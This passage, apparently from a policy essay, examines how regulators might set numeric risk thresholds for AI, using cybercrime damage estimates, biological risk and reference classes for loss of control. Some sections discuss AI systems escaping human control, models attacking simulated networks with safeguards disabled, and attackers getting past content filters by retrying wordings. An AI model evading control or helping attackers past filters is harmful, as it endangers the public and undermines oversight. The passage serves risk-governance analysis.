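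The second step also has gaps. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If nobody lists a route to harm, it gets no share of the limit, like the sixth failure in the warehouse example.

Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in starting from risk. A common limit would help a company divide its safety work sensibly between threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company could also replace one safeguard with a better one, because it would have committed to a level of risk, not to particular safeguards. Apart from unreliable estimates, their main worry is that a firm limit would give analysts an incentive to produce low numbers. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. That is reasonable while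 the estimates are poor, but it lets a company explain away a result it dislikes.

### What the EU code asks and what companies have written

The European Union lets each AI developer set its own threshold for acceptable risk. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate how likely and severe each systemic risk is, but they may do so in words rather than numbers. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin, and a company may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

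OpenAI's framework divides the risks from cyberattacks, from biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control into three tiers each. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It says it estimates the probability of harm, but it doesn't give an acceptable probability for any tier. As part of its safety margin, it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

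AI companies typically don't give a number for the risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

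A company that hasn't stated how much risk it will tolerate can't justify that amount. It still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders have to infer how much from the safeguards it chose. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated limit would make it easier to notice when a company weakened its standards. They found policies that had become less specific or less demanding without a clear explanation.

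The scores warrant some caution because Stelling and her coauthors work for SaferAI, which helped design the framework behind the criteria, and because they graded written commitments, not what companies do in practice. The low marks could also be partly due to the field being young. But even a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 54 percent overall and 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk.

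Several companies use a kind of base rate by comparing their models' risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Small increases in risk could add up from one model to the next, as with the chain of predicates for medical devices. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this drift because that baseline is fixed.

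### Whether AI should borrow from other industries

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for applying lessons from older industries to AI. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing risks against benefits. Developers must then show that their products meet that level, and outside inspectors check the products before and after approval. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches one.

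This argument for borrowing a procedure doesn't depend on any number from another industry. An AI regulator could publish a limit, require evidence and send inspectors without deciding whether chatbots are comparable to airliners.

Borrowing the number is more controversial. In February 2025 the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together experts from AI companies, governments, and the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. In their summary, the organizers discuss aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, taken from Koessler and colleagues, under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants saw two main obstacles to a similar threshold for AI. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to count, and they are general-purpose, so their uses are hard to foresee.

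Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss thresholds. The history supports their view that regulators can set a limit while a technology is new. American officials were proposing maximum accident frequencies in 1973, six years before Three Mile Island, and British regulators set a limit for Concorde before it carried passengers.

The reply is weaker on checking whether a system complies. Nuclear engineers could work from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, but AI developers have no comparable list of parts. Many AI risks also depend on people who are trying to cause harm and will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Sabotage poses the same problem for reactors and aircraft, but their calculated failure rates usually exclude it.

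Participants also warned against applying one standard to every kind of AI risk, because the evidence differs between them. Cyberattacks have already caused billions in damage. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage, and the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. An analyst could use such cases to estimate a base rate and then estimate how much AI may add to it. For biological weapons, the nearest precedent may be a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people, but that was an accident rather than an attack by amateurs. No model has yet escaped human control and killed 50 people, so the historical base rate for that risk is zero.

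Russell seems to favor separate limits. He urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning in AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note to World*. SB 53 applies the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to every kind of catastrophe it covers, from a cyberattack to a model that evades its developer's control.

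## Deriving a numeric threshold for an AI system step by step

A regulator can try the same six tasks on an AI system: choose a comparison, choose a unit, adjust, apportion, verify and revise. How many the regulator can complete depends on the risk. The table covers software that takes over a job people have long done, criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, and an AI system that escapes human control.

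| Task | Software replacing people | AI-assisted cybercrime | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Recorded human errors | Rough estimate of worldwide damage | No record |
| Exposure unit | One task | One year | One year |
| Adjustment | Policy choice | Policy choice | Policy choice |
| Apportionment | Isolated and shared errors | Developers and release conditions | Developers |
| Verification | Trials, except for shared errors | Simulated attacks and audits | Mostly expert judgment |
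| Revision | Needs a continuing human record | Every few months | After each major advance |

### Software that replaces a measured human task

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants software to copy doctors' prescriptions into its computers. Technicians now do this job. They enter 50 million prescriptions a year and make 500 errors that harm a patient, so the base rate is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per prescription. The regulator wants a clear improvement before it accepts an unfamiliar technology, so it sets the adjustment factor at one half. The overall limit is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁶ per prescription, or 250 harmful errors a year.

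Technicians mostly make separate mistakes, but identical copies of the software all make the same mistake when given the same input. Suppose the software confuses a newly launched drug with an older one. The chain fills 400 prescriptions a day for the new drug, nobody notices the fault for ten days, and one mistake in ten harms a patient. The fault harms 400 people, nearly as many as the technicians harm in a year.

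The regulator can correct for this by giving shared faults their own part of the limit. If it allows 150 harmful errors a year from isolated mistakes and 100 from shared faults, the chain may have one fault of this size every four years on average. If the chain notices such faults within a day, each one harms 40 people, and the same allowance covers an average of five faults every two years.

By the rule of three, a million prescriptions without a harmful error would show that the rate of isolated mistakes is below its limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The chain handles that many in about a week. Evidence about shared faults depends on the number of new drugs the software has handled, rather than the number of prescriptions. The chain would need 12 years without a shared fault to show that such faults happen less than once every four years. It could learn much sooner how quickly its staff notice faults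 by planting some in a test system and timing the response.

The chain also stops collecting data on human errors once the software handles every prescription. If it left a tenth of the prescriptions to technicians, it would record about 50 harmful human errors a year, enough to detect a large change in the base rate. But if the software only just met its limit, this arrangement would harm about 25 more patients a year than switching completely.

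### A dollar limit for AI-assisted cybercrime

Cybercrime has a record too, though a much worse one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use it to propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every AI company. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The derivation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. The FBI's count for 2024 was much lower, at $16.6 billion, but it covers only losses reported to the agency.

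Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, which locks a victim's files until it pays, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million in damage per success, or $100 billion in all. They then suppose that Anthropic gives the public access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model of April 2026. This adds 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of the new ones succeed:

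5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 percent comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, designed by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the model completed in 6 of 10 runs. All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this harm by a factor for each way of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
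|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download and modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through servers with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion in California's law as the limit. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives 0.015, so safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. But the law's figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. They acknowledge this mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

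The proposal also includes a capability threshold, under which a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget.

### Which of the inputs are assumptions

Only the $500 billion total and the simulated attack have outside support. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total. The increase in attempts and the release multipliers are also their own illustrative values.

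In this division, the $155 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues assign to ransomware looks far too high. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the harm from one type of ransomware gang by the same kind of multiplication. Ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year with a 6.4 percent success rate and $0.8 million in damage per success, cause about $102 million in harm a year. They checked this result against gang members' likely incomes and against worldwide ransom payments, which came to $813 million in 2024. Their figures put total damage at about five times the ransom, and at that ratio all ransomware would cause about $4 billion in damage a year. Hidden payments could explain part of the gap between $4 billion and $155 billion, but probably not all of it.

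The conclusion about public release still holds if the FBI's $16.6 billion is used as the baseline for the whole world, because public access would add about $2.3 billion a year. Nobody has measured the increase in attempts, which is assumed to range from 2 to 20 percent. With the $500 billion baseline, however, the assumed increase would have to be nearly 70 times too high for the total to fall below $1 billion.

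The total counts only additional attacks. If existing criminals also used the model, and matched the success rates assumed for the additional attacks in the six more common categories, it would be about $164 billion. The total also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI prevented 75 percent of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

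Most of the estimated harm does not depend on the capability that the threshold measures. Common attacks account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, and the calculation does not tie them to success in the simulated attack. A model that failed every run would therefore add about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark without reaching the threshold. Anterola and colleagues defend the threshold on other grounds. They argue that no model had completed the attack before 2026 and that the first success marked a real change in ability.

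The paper's statistical rule also needs repair, because a single success always satisfies it. The rule requires the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. With one completion in ten runs, the lower bound is already 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower bound above 5 percent would take at least three completions in ten runs.

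### Whether the baseline still holds

The $500 billion figure is meant to describe cybercrime without AI. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

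The NCSC's account supports the decision to model AI mainly as a source of more attacks. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The account also means that damage recorded from late 2026 onward includes harm from AI. If a regulator updated the no-AI baseline with those figures, the baseline would include some of that harm, and the estimated increase from AI would shrink. The regulator should keep the older figure as the baseline and track current damage separately.

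The success rates are out of date. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50.

Raising the success rate for attacks on large companies from 60 to 100 percent increases the total for public release only from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion. The success rate for attacks on hardened organizations, software suppliers and critical infrastructure matters more. Anterola and colleagues assumed that the extra, AI-assisted attempts on these targets would succeed at most 1 percent of the time. If those attempts succeeded as often as those of today's skilled attackers, 10 to 20 percent of the time, the added harm would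 rise from $0.25 billion to $3.6 billion.

With both changes, release to vetted customers would add $0.60 billion instead of $0.32 billion. If the true baseline were $1 trillion, it would add $1.2 billion and exceed the benchmark. In the July calculation, it did not exceed the benchmark under any baseline.

These revised rates are probably too high for real networks, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested one of the two models on real software and hardware, found success rates of 63 percent on easy tasks, 39 percent on hard ones and zero on the hardest. Still, a threshold published in July and based on April tests needed new inputs by December. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling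 every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend.

### Why biological risk gets no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula but count casualties instead of dollars, and they don't assign values to its terms. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. An error in the cyber estimate will eventually show up in damage records, but there are no outcomes to check a biological estimate against.

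They also found no suitable test. The simulated network attack runs from beginning to end, whereas most biological tests measure knowledge or planning. AI models already do very well on some of these tests. The later stages of a biological attack depend more on materials and hands-on laboratory skill, so better answers to written questions may barely change the overall chance of success. Anthropic's trials come closer to measuring the whole process. People helped by one of its models scored 1.82 times as high as a comparison group. With a later model, the ratio was 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. A still later model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

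Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could apply when experts estimate that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, mainly at the stages that now hold attackers back. A doubling is easier to estimate than an absolute probability, but it does not set a limit on risk. Doubling a chance of 1 in a million adds far less risk than doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows which starting chance is closer to the truth.

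### Candidate comparisons for loss of control

In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected groups of past events that might stand in for the missing record of loss of control and used each to estimate the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction within 50 years:

| Comparison | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
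| Serious AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Major defects in products such as cars and drugs | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The result also depends on the type of average used. An ordinary weighted average of all the comparisons is about 4 percent, but a geometric average, which gives the largest values less influence, is about 0.03 percent.

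The species comparison is intuitive because people often argue that humans could fare under a more intelligent AI as other animals have fared under humans. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. But Freitas-Groff points out that other intelligent species have not caused extinctions. Dividing by the eight great ape species lowers the estimate to 6 percent, and dividing by 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent. The causes may also differ, since hunting and disease killed many of those animals.

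Inventions are a more natural reference class for AI, but none has wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends on a starting assumption. Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With seven threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5 / 8, or about 6 percent. With 80, it is 0.5 / 81, or about 0.6 percent. The estimate therefore varies roughly tenfold depending on which inventions count as threatening. The absence of extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to record one.

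Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing whichever comparison suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is a fair defense of using the classes to start a forecast, but they cannot supply a threshold. Forklift deaths could serve as a base rate for a limit because society had tolerated forklifts. The extinction rate of mammoths does not reflect a risk that anyone accepted in exchange for a benefit, so it cannot be used to decide how much risk people should accept.

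The limit has to come from another source, such as the natural extinction risk Russell used. The comparisons can then help estimate whether AI meets it. Even the lowest average in the table, spread over 50 years, is about 1 in a million per year, which is a hundred times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

A regulator must also define the event the threshold covers. Freitas-Groff's comparisons suggest that AI might control 16 to 26 percent of the resources people now control, depending on the averaging method. That figure is much larger than the chance of extinction. A limit on extinction risk alone would not cover a permanent loss of human control that everyone survived. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn against reducing a set of interacting scenarios to one simplified score.

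AI systems that automate AI research could make loss of control more likely. Anterola and colleagues measure how fast a company's models improve on a combined index of test scores, rather than estimating the harm from such systems. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and the model did not cross the threshold.

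This threshold is based on a real base rate, but one that measures progress rather than harm. Anterola and colleagues chose the factor of five to fit the language that three leading companies had already adopted. The threshold also detects acceleration only after it has happened, when the company already has the model that could speed up the next round.

### Years, models or queries

The prescription is a good unit for the pharmacy software because each one is a separate chance of harm. A query is not a good unit for a general-purpose AI system, because a single cyberattack may take thousands of queries and nobody can count queries to a model that criminals have downloaded. The danger of loss of control might also arise during training or internal use, before any customer has sent a query.

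Limits per query also become impractically small. If a service answers a billion queries a day and its developer is allowed to add a 1 in a million yearly chance of catastrophe, each query can add less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to that chance, on average. A limit per model is easier to enforce, since a company can test each model before release, but the total allowed risk then grows with the number of releases. For cybercrime and loss of control, it makes more sense to set the overall limit per year and derive each model's share from it.

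### Sharing a limit among developers

If five developers equally share the $1 billion yearly limit on added cybercrime, each may add $200 million, and the permitted exposure for a model like Mythos Preview falls from 1.5 to 0.3 percent of public access. A limit on the yearly chance of losing control can be divided the same way, because small probabilities roughly add. If the total limit is 1 in a million, each developer gets 1 in 5 million.

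Harm from cybercrime can't simply be added up across developers, because a criminal needs only one model. If four developers keep to 0.3 percent and the fifth offers its model to everyone, criminals will use the fifth, and the added harm will be close to the full $67.9 billion. Google DeepMind's safety framework acknowledges that its measures protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

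OpenAI and some other companies assess a model's risk by comparing it with what competitors have already released. By that measure, the first company to release a dangerous model uses up the limit, and later companies appear to add almost no risk. This comparison is reasonable for judging whether withholding one more model would help, but it cannot keep the total risk within a limit.

A better rule would apply the same exposure limit to all models of similar ability and reserve part of the total for newcomers. The regulator would have to guess how many such models there will be. HSE gave up its limit for a whole program of reactors because of the same problem. But companies replace AI models within months, so an AI regulator could correct a bad guess much sooner than a nuclear regulator could.

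### Attackers who adapt

Suppose an AI company's filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 20 wordings still has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter, if each try is independent. The release multipliers therefore need to reflect the share of determined attackers who eventually succeed, not the 5 percent of requests that get through.

Criminals who are denied access to a model can also get it through the illegal resellers that the NCSC described, or switch to another model. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and AISI reported that the gap had since narrowed. Restricting a model to vetted customers may therefore mostly give defenders time to fix weaknesses.

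Past attack counts reflect the limits attackers faced at the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people was the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that limit. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in their ability to coordinate AI tools, rather than in technical skill. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers largely by skill. They assume 20 million simple malware attacks a year and 5,000 extra ransomware attempts against large companies. If AI turned one in 1,000 of those simple attacks into an attempt against a large company, there would be 20,000 extra attempts.

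### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that develops AI risk models, propose using expert estimates where records are lacking. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers map each route from an AI system to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of every step. Independent experts would audit the result, and regulators would compare it with a limit set in advance. Developers would use test scores as inputs to this calculation, not as measures of risk in themselves.

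The 1975 American Reactor Safety Study is a good precedent for this approach. It estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident into smaller events, long before there were enough accidents to calculate a rate. Writing out the steps also lets critics change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why the reactor precedent may not carry over. Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose AI system has no bounded list of possible failures, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Experts also struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities, where events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check the calibration of estimates for catastrophes that have never happened.

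Errors multiply along a chain of steps. If experts overestimate the probability of each of six steps by 50 percent, the final probability is 11 times too high. Anterola and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their own work. Multiplying step-by-step estimates, most of them from Barrett and colleagues, gave an 8.4 percent chance of a successful attack on a large company, while the simulated attack had given 60 percent. They used the higher figure and did not explain the sevenfold difference.

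Eliciting good estimates from experts is also slow. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues modeled nine cyber scenarios, but only one had estimates from a human panel. SaferAI's method also uses language models as simulated experts. This is much faster, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

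Estimates like these are most useful when the result is far from the limit. The estimated added harm from publicly releasing a model like Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion under every baseline from the FBI's count to $1 trillion, and a regulator could reasonably act on that. Whether release to vetted customers stays under the limit depends on how often identity checks admit criminals and how often stolen accounts go unnoticed. Companies could measure both, and a regulator should ask for those measurements before accepting any estimate.
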